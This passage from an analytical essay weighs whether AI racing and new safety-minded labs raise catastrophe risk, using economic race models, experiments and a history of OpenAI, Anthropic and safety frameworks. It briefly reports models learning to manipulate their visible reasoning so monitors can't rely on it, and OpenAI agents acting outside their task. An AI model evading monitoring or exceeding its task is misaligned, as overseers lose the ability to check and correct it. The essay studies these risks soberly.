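Bostrom's results depend heavily on AGI making people live much longer. The economist Charles Jones separates that benefit from economic growth in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), a working paper later published in a journal as *The AI Dilemma* (2024). He considers an AI that raises growth from 2% to 10% a year but carries a one-off risk of killing everyone.

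The risk worth taking depends on how fast extra money loses its value as people get richer. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, society should accept a risk of up to about 35%. Economists often assume that extra money loses its value faster than that, and two standard versions of this assumption lower the limit to 4.9% and 1.9%. Even infinite wealth would raise these limits only to 7.1% and 2.6%, because both versions put a ceiling on wellbeing.

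If AI also halves the death rate, the same two limits rise to 29% and 26.5%. The ceiling doesn't apply to longer lives, because people value an extra year of life more as they get richer. The case for speed is therefore much stronger for people who expect AGI to cure ageing than for those who mainly expect it to make us rich.

Jones's limits, such as the 97%, apply to a choice between using AI and never using it. He adds that it may be best to delay until the risk stops falling. Houlden (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, extended the model to pauses, and in August 2025 he reported an error in his code. The corrected version finds that some pause is optimal for certain settings. Jones says that his model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people would consider the chance of extinction worse, and they should set lower limits.

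We cannot use any of these models to work out how much safer AGI would be after another year of work. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) acknowledges that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses an illustrative scenario with a discount of 0.25% a month, equivalent to Maria's 3% a year. At full speed in that scenario, an extra month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard, the danger added up over the whole period, by 0.083, more than thirty times the reduction needed to offset the discount.

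But Gan fitted the scenario to judgements by the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts. That group puts the risk of catastrophe at 75% at full speed and about 40% under strict regulation. Anyone who starts from those figures will find delay valuable. In the same model, delay can also increase the danger if the extra months add little safety knowledge while existing AI models remain hazardous. Maria can't use the 2.5 points without an estimate of what researchers would do with the year.

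### Is an early AGI a safer one?

OpenAI has argued that getting to AGI sooner could itself be safer. In a 2023 plan, its leaders distinguished the time until AGI from the takeoff, the period in which the first AGI leads to much more powerful successors. Many of them thought the safest combination was "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds", which they expected to make coordination easier and leave more time to learn about safety from real systems.

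Their argument relied partly on what AI researchers call a compute overhang. Suppose labs stop training new models for three years, but chip factories keep working and the available computing power doubles every six months. A lab that starts again would have 64 times as much as when it stopped. It could make several models' worth of progress in one jump, with no chance to study the models in between. Bostrom lists this among the ways a pause could backfire, and adds that better algorithms could accumulate in the same way.

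The argument that an early start makes the takeoff slower is strongest if chips improve at the same rate whatever the labs do. Critics reply that the race after OpenAI released ChatGPT led chipmakers to invest far more in AI hardware. Some defenders of early development accept this but still think starting early makes the takeoff slower.

OpenAI was adding to the supply of chips while it warned about an overhang of unused ones. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay by the company's chief scientist, says that after about 2017 OpenAI sought "much more compute" than it had originally planned. Anthropic's roughly $800 billion of computing commitments also give suppliers a reason to build more. Racing to use the existing chips therefore pays for the next batch. If these companies were mainly worried about the overhang, they could have asked governments to limit how fast it grew.

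A pause doesn't have to end in a jump, either. In Gan's *Risk Ceilings* model, computing power quadruples in a year, so a lab that starts a year late can follow its original development path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the difference for safety. Under one such plan, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. In this model, the growth in computing power during a delay makes the lab safer only if safety research is productive enough and somebody stops the lab from using all its chips to catch up. The overhang is a good objection to a pause that ends without limits, but a much weaker one to a slower pace with limits on training.

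OpenAI's preferred combination also needs a slow takeoff, which short timelines don't guarantee. Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, say that by March 2028 AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research alongside its staff. If AI speeds up AI research, progress could accelerate sharply. In Gan's scenario the takeoff lasts 18 months, but half of the progress happens in the last three months. According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a summary of the philosopher's views, a lab that starts a year behind stays about a year behind when progress is steady, but a sharp upturn could put the first lab many effective years ahead and make everyone race harder. A lab that wants a slow takeoff should be wary of automating its own research quickly.

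### Letting AI do the safety research

The same automation might also speed up safety research. Altman and Pachocki argue that alignment is so hard that researchers will need AI systems to help them test ideas, find mistakes and explore alternatives. On this view, safety researchers' time is worth more once they have strong models to work with.

Pachocki offers some evidence from OpenAI's work, where an improvement in capabilities gave safety researchers a new tool. When models began writing out their reasoning before answering, staff could read it and look for bad intentions. OpenAI tries not to train the reasoning itself to look good, so that a model has no direct incentive to hide anything there.

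Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely on the tool less and less, partly because newer models are better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it down. He also warns that progress in alignment may not outpace progress in general intelligence by enough. His example supports advancing AI far enough to get a useful tool, but it also gives researchers a reason to stop and use the tool before the next model makes it less reliable.

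*A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, by an author at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objects that the plan to use AI to solve alignment is circular. Nobody knows how to build an AI that reliably tries to solve alignment, because that would itself require a solution to alignment. It is also unknown whether an AI able to solve the problem would arrive before one able to cause a catastrophe. If the dangerous ability comes first, a lab working towards the useful one would cause a catastrophe before reaching it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also acknowledges that AI able to build its own successors might increase the risk of humans losing control.

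A defender can answer that AI could help a great deal long before it could solve alignment alone. That seems right, and it describes the present fairly well. According to company figures reported by Fortune (2026), more than half of the tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully in four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. But safety researchers could use such assistants today without anyone training a stronger model. The argument for speed works only if the next model helps safety research more than it adds to the problem, and a lab making this argument should say how much of the model's time will go to safety.

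Bostrom suggests going fast first and pausing later: "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety work to be most productive just after AGI exists, when researchers can test the real system before its full release. In his models, the best policy under many settings is to pause for months or a few years at that point, and sometimes even to reach it faster. The plan requires developers to stop when their product is most valuable. Bostrom notes that any leading developer is only a few months ahead, so developers who rush to AGI under this plan could easily end up skipping the pause.

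### Building better AI as a defence

Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models is that the world will need them to defend against dangerous AI. Models are becoming better than people at breaking into computer systems. He wants defenders to use the best available models to fix critical systems while there is still time. Later, he thinks, they will need powerful, aligned AI to stop rogue agents as they act and to invent new protections, including against engineered pathogens.

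If a careless developer will have a powerful model next year, it may be better for defenders to have one first. This argument can persuade even someone who wishes nobody were building AGI. Officials make a national version of it about China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, for example, said that America can't pause because the Chinese won't, according to Axios.

However, a defensive model helps only if it does what its developers want. Pachocki writes that OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face attack respected a ban on manipulating people but clearly took other actions outside their task. A lab that trains a smarter model for defence may create another threat, and its rivals can cite that model as a reason to train their own. Attackers may also steal or copy what defenders build.

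His most urgent example does not require a smarter model. If the best current models can find weaknesses in hospitals and power grids, labs can give the people who run those systems early access and help them make repairs. Training the next model would help later, but it would also use staff and computing power that could do this work now.

Pachocki qualifies his own argument, writing that the need for defence must not become "an excuse for recklessness". He believes no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer, and he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the labs share safety standards. His warning deserves more weight than his case for continuing, because he works for a company that profits from training smarter models. A lab that trains its next model for defence should be able to name an attack that the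 new model could stop and the current one couldn't.

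## Does one more lab make the race more dangerous?

How much danger a new lab adds depends largely on how its rivals respond. Researchers can't easily observe how much of a rival's haste comes from one new competitor, so they have built models in which they can add a lab and change nothing else. In most of these models, an extra lab adds danger, but the models leave out much of the good that founders hope to do.

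### Skill, caution and enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early model that researchers still use as a starting point. In it, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

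A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who builds the AI, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. With *n* teams, each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than letting a rival win. The cut also makes its own AI more dangerous, which costs it ε in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at

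s = μ/(en)

or at full safety if that number is above 1. With μ and *e* both equal to 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 1/2 and three teams choose 1/3, so the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. The third team doesn't make cutting corners any more useful for winning. It makes each team less likely to win, and therefore less likely to suffer from its own missing precautions.

If every team knows the others' capabilities, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. If *e* is 0.5 and the leader is 0.4 ahead, it chooses a safety level of 0.8, which leaves a 20% risk. If a new team arrives 0.1 behind the leader, the safety level falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80%. A newcomer weaker than the existing second team would change nothing. In this version, a founder does harm if her lab nearly catches the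 leader, and she makes the race safer only if her lab overtakes the leader by more than the leader's old lead.

The table uses the paper's formulas with enmity set to 0.5. When μ is 1, dropping all precautions helps a team as much as going from the lowest skill to the highest would. When μ is 5, it helps only a fifth as much as that change in skill.

| What each team knows | Two teams, μ = 1 | Five teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 5 | Five teams, μ = 5 |
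|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

Extra teams lower the risk only when skill matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought real teams were close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build or which route would work. Rivals can now test each other's models because labs sell access to them, so the bottom row looks closer to the present, though labs still keep unreleased models secret.

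The enmity term, *e*, matters for labs whose founders distrusted an existing lab. OpenAI's founders feared that Hassabis might create an AGI dictatorship, which in this model means an *e* close to 1. Brockman's remark that it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies implies a low *e*. A founder who starts a lab out of distrust adds a team and may also add enmity. Armstrong and colleagues recommend that rivals instead build trust, share discoveries and merge their projects.

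However, every team in the model has the same enmity and chooses its safety level only to maximise its own payoff, so no team is inherently more careful than the others. The model can show how competition makes otherwise similar labs less cautious, but a founder who claims to be different will say that it leaves out labs like hers.

### How long a racing lab will wait

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, quantifies the pressure to race by asking how much an extra month of delay must reduce the danger before a racing lab will accept it.

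Each lab in his model gives 5% of its computing power to safety research and divides the rest between capability research and customers. A lab that does less capability research takes longer to reach each new level of capability, and its safety researchers learn more in the meantime. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all of them. Otherwise, every lab keeps its business, and one also wins a prize, which Gan describes as commercial leadership. Finishing early improves a lab's odds of winning the prize but doesn't guarantee it.

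The calculation uses these symbols:

- *V* is the amount by which one more month of delay lowers the cumulative hazard.
- *N* is the number of labs.
- *r* is the monthly discount rate, 0.25%.
- *B* is the value of each lab's business, and Π is the value of the prize. Gan sets Π = 3*B*.
- κ is how strongly the prize rewards a head start. Gan uses 7.5% a month, so a lab that finishes a year before a rival has 2.5 times the rival's odds of winning.

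Suppose *N* labs are tied and one of them considers finishing a month later. In Gan's main version, that lab causes 1/*N* of the danger, so the delay would lower the total hazard by only *V*/*N*.

The delay costs the lab *r*, because its money arrives later. It also lowers the lab's chance of winning, initially 1/*N*, by κ × (1/*N*) × (1 − 1/*N*). The prize is worth Π, and the lab is worth *B* + Π/*N* on average. The lower chance of winning therefore costs the lab a share of its value equal to κ × (*N* − 1)/*N* × Π/(Π + *NB*).

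The lab waits if *V*/*N* covers both costs. Multiplying everything by *N* gives the condition

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1) × Π/(Π + NB)

With three labs, the right-hand side is 3 × 0.25% plus 7.5% × 2 × 3/6, or about 8.3% a month. With two labs it is 5.0%, and with four it is 10.6%. These percentages measure cumulative hazard, so 8.3% means the month must lower total hazard by 0.083, which is different from lowering the probability of catastrophe by 8.3 percentage points.

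| Labs | Hazard a month of delay must remove | Share of computing power in capability research | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 5.0% | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four, racing | 10.6% | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Any number, with the best common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The bottom row assumes a common rule that sets the same research share for every lab, chosen to maximise their joint value. Some lab wins the prize whatever that share is, so the labs as a group gain nothing by racing for it. They also count all of the danger, instead of the 1/*N* that each lab counts when it chooses alone.

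Most of the pressure comes from the chance to take the prize from a rival, which accounts for 7.5 points of the 8.3% that three labs demand. Each new lab adds another rival. The third lab raises the risk by 22 points. The fourth raises it by only six, to 81%, and a fifth leaves it there, because the labs can't spend more than 95% of their computing power on capability research when 5% goes to safety.

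### A careful newcomer against no newcomer

Gan also models a case in which one of the three labs holds its capability research at 0.06%, the level of the common rule, whatever the others do. The other two then cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. This suggests that slowing down alone is worthwhile for a lab that already exists, although it achieves only 27% of the risk reduction that all three would get from the common rule.

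A founder deciding whether to start a lab should compare the 57% with the 53% for two labs and no newcomer, a comparison Gan doesn't make. On his figures, even a newcomer that does almost no capability research leaves the world four points worse off than if it had never been started.

But those four points depend on an odd assumption in Gan's main version, that the total danger at a given speed is the same however many labs there are. Adding a third lab therefore cuts each existing lab's share of the danger from a half to a third. Each lab counts only its own share, so the existing two race harder, even if the new lab does almost nothing. It's hard to believe a real company would speed up for that reason.

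In a second version of Gan's model, each lab carries a fixed amount of danger of its own. A rough calculation from his formulas puts the risk with two labs at about 56%. The nearly idle newcomer raises it by about one percentage point, which is just the danger from her own small programme.

But no founder plans to run a lab like this, because it would finish about four years after its rivals. If she instead put 10% of her computing power into capability research, she would be about ten months behind the other two labs. They would put in 46% of theirs, and the risk would be 68%. At 5%, she would be about 14 months behind and the risk would be 65%. Both risks are well above the 53% or 56% there would be without her.

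Her models account for only part of the increase. If the lab with 10% in research caused no danger, its rivals would still choose 46%, and the risk would be about 59%. In Gan's scenario, a new lab that stays close enough to compete makes the outcome worse even if its own AI is perfectly safe.

A defender of the careful lab can object that in Gan's model every lab finishes its takeoff and adds its own danger, so a newcomer never replaces another lab. If only the first AGI mattered, a safe newcomer that won would replace a riskier winner, which was the main benefit of entry in the earlier example with a 30% risk. People who expect the first AGI to determine what happens to later ones should therefore give Gan's result less weight.

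The number of labs also affects whether the others slow down when one does. If the labs start out level and one slows slightly, the others slow too only if the prize exceeds *N*(*N* − 2) times *B*. With three labs, that threshold is 3*B*, which is the prize Gan assumes, so a small slowdown by one lab has no effect on the rest. With four labs, the threshold rises to 8*B*, and if the prize is smaller than that, the others speed up when one slows down.

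### Where Gan's numbers come from

The 75% risk with three labs is the AI Futures Project's judgement, not a finding of the model. Gan then chose κ so that three racing labs would put half their computing power into capability research. His model shows how the risk would change with the number of labs if AGI were this dangerous and labs raced for a prize. It can't show that either assumption is true.

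Other assumptions give different figures. The risk with three labs is 49% if the prize rewards a head start half as strongly, and 81% if it rewards one twice as strongly. Gan also tries a full-speed risk of 25%, which he treats as a cautious lower case. The common rule then reduces risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no value of κ leads labs to choose the 50% research share he started from.

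His second version, with a fixed danger for each lab, also weakens the claim that more competitors always make each lab race harder. Its formula requires a month of delay to remove 8.3% of the danger with three labs, 8.0% with four and 7.5% with five, so each lab slows down a little as others join. The total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one lab to five, because each new lab adds some danger. He presents this as a numerical result, not a general law.

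Labs in the model can't choose to put more into safety, which is what a safety-focused founder says she would do. Gan does test requiring all three labs to devote 25% of their computing power to safety instead of 5%. The labs then also raise capability research from 50% to 75% by taking computing power away from customers. The risk falls to 54%, but it would have fallen further if capability research had stayed at 50%. For the same reason, he expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, not to slow the race. The companies promised controls and outside audits but accepted no limit on speed.

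The model also doesn't account for who wins. A single lab would have no rival to beat and would take all of the danger into account, so it would move as slowly as labs under the common rule. By that measure, Google alone would have been the safest developer in 2015. But OpenAI's founders worried about what Google might do with a working AGI, and Gan counts only catastrophes in which AI fails or escapes human control. Someone who thinks a monopoly on AGI would be nearly as bad as such a catastrophe could accept all of Gan's arithmetic and still want a second lab.

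Besides a common rule, Gan finds that the pressure would also go away if every lab published all its capability findings at once, because none could get ahead of the others. Each lab's research would also speed up everyone, so each would have to take into account all the danger it added. In the model, labs then slow to the same pace as under the common rule.

OpenAI's founders also believed in openness, but openness works differently when only one lab practices it. Google could copy OpenAI's advances, as Karpathy complained, without having to publish its own. Gan adds that, in practice, releases come late, labs keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what domestic labs publish. Labs would have to solve all three problems before openness had the effect he describes.

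### When labs compete for the same resources

In Gan's model, each new lab has its own computing power. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that must divide scarce resources between speed, which raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe when it arrives. In this model, a newcomer can make the race more dangerous even if it adds no new resources.

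In practice, the founders of a new lab take some resources from existing labs and add others to the industry. Anthropic's founders took their skills away from OpenAI, but the company's computing commitments probably add to the industry's total spending. Each model therefore describes part of what happens when a lab is founded, and in both the extra firm raises the risk.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical market size above which firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Below that size, firms can expect to gain from achieving it. In a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three researchers work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so the firm may as well try to win. Founders who say that somebody will build AGI anyway reason similarly. In the model, though,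 firms race because others are racing, so each founder who enters for this reason makes the argument more convincing to the next.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but its effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses when the number of firms passes the critical size. When there are few firms, extra resources can make development safer, because firms spend some of them on safety. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. Existing labs would have commercial reasons to welcome such a policy, so their support would be weak evidence that it was safe.

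In the same model, according to UChicago Harris, if one company can convince the others that it will move cautiously, they should slow down too. A government project that put safety first could have a similar effect. This is more encouraging for founders than Gan's result, in which rivals ignore a small slowdown and respond only partly to a large one.

However, the commitment has to be credible. A public lab with a fixed budget and no need for customers might convince others that it will keep its word. A start-up that must raise money every year from investors who want it to win will find that harder.

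*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies when two firms can hold each other to a slower pace, but its model doesn't allow a third firm to enter.

### People playing the race

The people who run labs may not behave like the firms in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online to play rival companies and analysed the choices of 338 participants in 172 pairs.

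In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also had a higher immediate payoff, at 2.4 units instead of 1 if the opponent played Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the opponent played Unsafe. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on it had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units, and players who tied shared the prize.

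The winner could then lose everything in a setback. A winner who had played Unsafe in every round faced a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of one, depending on their group, and a winner who had played it half the time faced half that chance. The loser kept the payments from each round and faced no setback.

The researchers had registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. People didn't play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. Their willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task didn't predict how they played the race either.

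The researchers then searched the data for other patterns, and the clearest was that players reacted to each other. When two players were level and one had just played Safe, that player's odds of playing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe. For a player otherwise equally likely to choose either move, that means a chance of about 65% instead of 50%.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker. When both players had just played Safe, being one step behind was associated with about a third higher odds of playing Unsafe. That result was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the researchers didn't account for each player's first move (p = 0.113). Among players who had just played Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimate shows slightly more Unsafe play by those who were ahead. "Drives" is therefore too strong a word for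 the title, as the researchers partly concede when they warn against reading these associations as causes.

If managers behave like these players, a founder should worry more about what her rivals see her do than about her exact place in the race. Her rivals might respond to a rushed release by rushing their own, but they might also match her restraint. Every race in this experiment had two players, though, so it can't show what happens when a third joins. The setback also hit only the winner, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm people outside the race. Han received funding for the work from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI.

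Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran the game with up to five players, but the players were language models. Adding competitors had no consistent effect across models. Even with two players, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 17% of the time over the first five rounds and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83%, compared with 56% for people.

In the larger races, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading. When the instructions described the company's executive as willing to take large risks, those rates rose to 50% and 63%, so it now played Unsafe more often when leading. Because the result depends so much on how the instructions describe an imaginary executive, it is poor evidence about how real executives behave.

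Pham and colleagues also checked whether a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time. Larger models may keep track better, but until someone shows that they do, these races are weak evidence of how a company would respond to a new rival.

### A newcomer who changes her rivals or the law

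Defenders of careful labs hope that the founder of a new one will teach her rivals better safety methods or help pass a law. Gan's model doesn't include a founder who does either, but his figures give some idea of how much she would have to achieve. Suppose two labs are racing at a risk of 53%, and her lab, as an ordinary third competitor, would raise it to 75%.

Her example might lead all the labs to spend more on safety. If all three raised their safety share from 5% to 25%, the risk would be 54%, still slightly higher than if she had stayed out of the race.

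Better safety research might help more. If the founder's discoveries made every lab's safety work 50% more productive, the risk would fall from 75% to 59%, which is still higher than if she had stayed out. If they doubled its productivity, the risk would fall to 44%, and founding the lab would have been worthwhile. For her lab to reduce the risk this way, she would have to share the discoveries with her competitors, and they would have to be ones she couldn't have made as quickly without a frontier lab of her own.

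A law could reduce the risk the most. Suppose there would be no common rule without her, and that her lobbying gives the best common rule a probability *p* of passing. That rule cuts the risk from 75% to 6%, so the average risk with her lab is 75 − 69*p* percent. This is lower than the 53% risk without her only if *p* is more than about 32%. Gan also considers a weaker rule that delays AGI by at most 12 months and leaves a risk of 47%, which would need a 79% chance of passing. If the risk without her is 56%, as in the version with a fixed danger for each lab, the required probabilities fall to about 28% and 68%.

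These thresholds apply only to someone who adds a lab. A campaigner whose work from outside gave the same rule a 5% chance of passing would already have lowered the risk, because two labs would be racing instead of three. The founder must therefore show that owning a lab gives her far more influence over the law than she would have without one.

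## What did the labs founded as safer alternatives change?

OpenAI and Anthropic have existed long enough for outsiders to check whether they brought AGI closer and whether they made other labs more careful.

### Who scaled the language models?

Critics of Anthropic often begin with its founders' work at OpenAI. Amodei co-led the team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, partly to support safety research. In 2017 his researchers began training AI on people's judgements of its behaviour, starting with a simulated figure that learned to do backflips. He wanted to try the technique on a language model that could discuss human values, but no existing model was good enough, so his team helped to build bigger ones. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned, and GPT-3 had 175 billion a year later.

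The journalist Karen Hao, who wrote a history of OpenAI, reports that Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all 10,000 chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer, when a few dozen chips counted as a lot. Some colleagues argued for growing the models more gradually. Amodei replied that OpenAI should scale as fast as possible but delay the release, which would give it time to make the model safe before a less careful developer caught up. OpenAI did scale fast, but it began offering commercial access to GPT-3 within weeks of announcing it.

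In January 2020 Amodei and three other future founders of Anthropic helped publish the "scaling laws", which describe how language models improve as developers add data, parameters and computing power. Anyone with enough money to train a larger model could now estimate how much better it would be. A researcher who wanted the field to slow down had a good reason to keep these findings private.

Critics call this moderate acceleration, because people who sincerely wanted safe AI made AI more capable sooner. Defenders reply that other companies would have built larger models anyway, and the sizes of rival models partly support this. In the year after GPT-2 appeared, Nvidia trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters, Google one with 11 billion and Microsoft one with 17 billion. The largest model had grown about elevenfold in a year. GPT-3 arrived three months after Microsoft's model and was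 ten times larger. If the other companies had kept up their earlier pace, they would have reached GPT-3's size in early 2021, so on this crude measure OpenAI reached that size about eight months sooner than others would have.

Eight months may be too low, since the other companies could have been responding to GPT-2. A company could also build one large model without committing most of its resources to the approach. Hao reports that after GPT-3, Jeff Dean, then head of Google's research division, urged colleagues to pool their computing power for a single giant model, and Google's leaders declined. Meta's leaders turned down a similar request from their own researchers. DeepMind did put more resources into language models, but Google's leaders didn't treat the matter as an emergency until OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They then merged their two AI labs, and Meta and the big Chinese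 companies also started spending heavily.

OpenAI's rivals had known about the methods for two years and changed their plans after seeing ChatGPT, which is good evidence that OpenAI sped up the industry. Some critics guess that it brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. That seems possible but hard to support, because Google had invented the underlying design, the transformer, and had the staff and computers to build such a product whenever its leaders decided to.

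### Did Anthropic hold anything back?

Anthropic said in March 2023 that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began offering Claude to customers once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. It also said it generally didn't publish capabilities research because it didn't want to speed up progress.

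If this account is right, Anthropic gave up a chance to launch the first hugely popular chatbot, along with the customers and investors OpenAI gained instead. But outsiders can't check how good the 2022 model was, and the delay could have slowed the industry only until ChatGPT appeared roughly half a year later. After that, Anthropic had little reason to keep waiting.

Holding Claude back may not have prevented the rush. Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in 2023 that OpenAI's leaders hurried to release ChatGPT after hearing that Anthropic was working on its own chatbot. Their sources were mostly anonymous, but if they are right, Anthropic sped up its rival merely by having a chatbot it might release. The race models give founders reason to fear this effect.

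Anthropic soon competed openly. In spring 2023 it told investors it planned to build a model ten times more capable than the best then available, at a cost of a billion dollars over 18 months. That year it released a version of Claude that could read about 75,000 words at once, three times as much as ChatGPT. In October 2024 it released an early agent that could operate a computer, the kind of product many safety researchers would once have warned against. But even some of its critics think it has released models less recklessly than OpenAI.

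Epoch AI, a research institute, found that the lead in AI capabilities changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, or about once every seven weeks. In November 2026, TheZvi reported in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch's capabilities index. So the two labs founded for the sake of safety are now at the front. Epoch's count shows that the race is close, but it doesn't show how much Anthropic's entry sped up progress, because OpenAI and Google might have overtaken each other just as often without a third competitor.

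Anthropic probably made AI progress somewhat faster, but any estimate in months is a guess, because we can't see how the years since 2021 would have gone without it. Its founders might have stayed at OpenAI and slowed it down from inside, or they might have helped it build the next model sooner. Anthropic's defenders argue that investors would have paid some other company to do the same research. That is plausible for the billions invested after ChatGPT, when investors wanted a share of almost any leading lab, but less so for the money from early backers such as Tallinn, who cared about safety and might not have funded an ordinary competitor.

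### What did the other labs copy?

Anthropic's best argument that it has raised standards is the responsible scaling policy it published in September 2023. Such a policy is a lab's published rule about which safeguards it must have in place if its models have dangerous capabilities. For example, if testers found that a new model could greatly help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic promised to strengthen its security and protections against misuse before releasing the model. It also promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Amodei hoped that governments would eventually make such promises binding.

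OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework three months later, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. That month, at an AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies each promised governments to publish such a framework. Twelve companies did so after the summit, according to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) of the risk-management nonprofit SaferAI. This looks like the race to the top that Amodei wanted, though rivals also had other reasons to publish.

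OpenAI had heard the idea from several sources. METR, then called ARC Evals, had helped develop it from outside the labs. Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, spent part of 2023 refining and promoting it. He had recently become a trustee of the body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, so he wasn't a neutral adviser. The British government had also asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its AI summit that November, and its recommended practices included "responsible capability scaling". OpenAI announced its Preparedness team the week before the summit.

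Anthropic's example may well have made OpenAI act sooner or promise more. Once one frontier lab had adopted such a policy, its rivals could hardly call the idea impractical. But METR and the British government could have made the same request of OpenAI if Anthropic had never existed. Three months is also a short time to write a framework from nothing, so OpenAI's staff had probably started before they saw Anthropic's version.

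Government pressure better explains when Google DeepMind published its framework, which came out four days before the Seoul summit and eight months after Anthropic's. But its staff could draw on Anthropic's and OpenAI's earlier policies, and the framework resembles them in defining dangerous levels of capability and planning tests to detect them.

The effect of a deadline is clearer among the companies that came later. At Seoul they had agreed to publish frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, which had gone well over a year without following Anthropic's example, all published frameworks or drafts that month. Mistral and Z.ai, the French and Chinese developers, had also signed at Seoul, but in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still urged both to publish a full framework.

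Christiano argued in 2023 that voluntary policies would make effective regulation more likely, though he didn't think they could replace it. He was partly right. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in an international review of AI risks, found that most such risk management was still voluntary but that a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some of it into law. Lawmakers find it easier to require what companies already do. These legal requirements may be the most lasting result of Anthropic's policy, although METR deserves some of the credit and did its part without building a frontier lab.

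Many of the frameworks were weak, however. Siméon Campos, who founded SaferAI, objected in 2023 that the scaling policies left out basic parts of risk management and let companies promise more than they delivered. SaferAI later scored the frameworks against 65 criteria. According to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), a company scores 0% for a practice it doesn't mention and 100% for one it carries out in an exemplary way. Anthropic scored highest in July 2025, with only 35%. Both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had scored higher in October 2024.

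Rival labs can also copy each other in weakening safety pledges. By July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases because of what competitors might do. Competition therefore probably helped to undo these pledges, even if it had also helped to spread them.

### How do the labs compare now?

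The Future of Life Institute's index is the broadest recent comparison. Its staff collected public documents and survey answers up to 3 June 2026, covering 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each area, deciding for themselves how to weight the indicators. The institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

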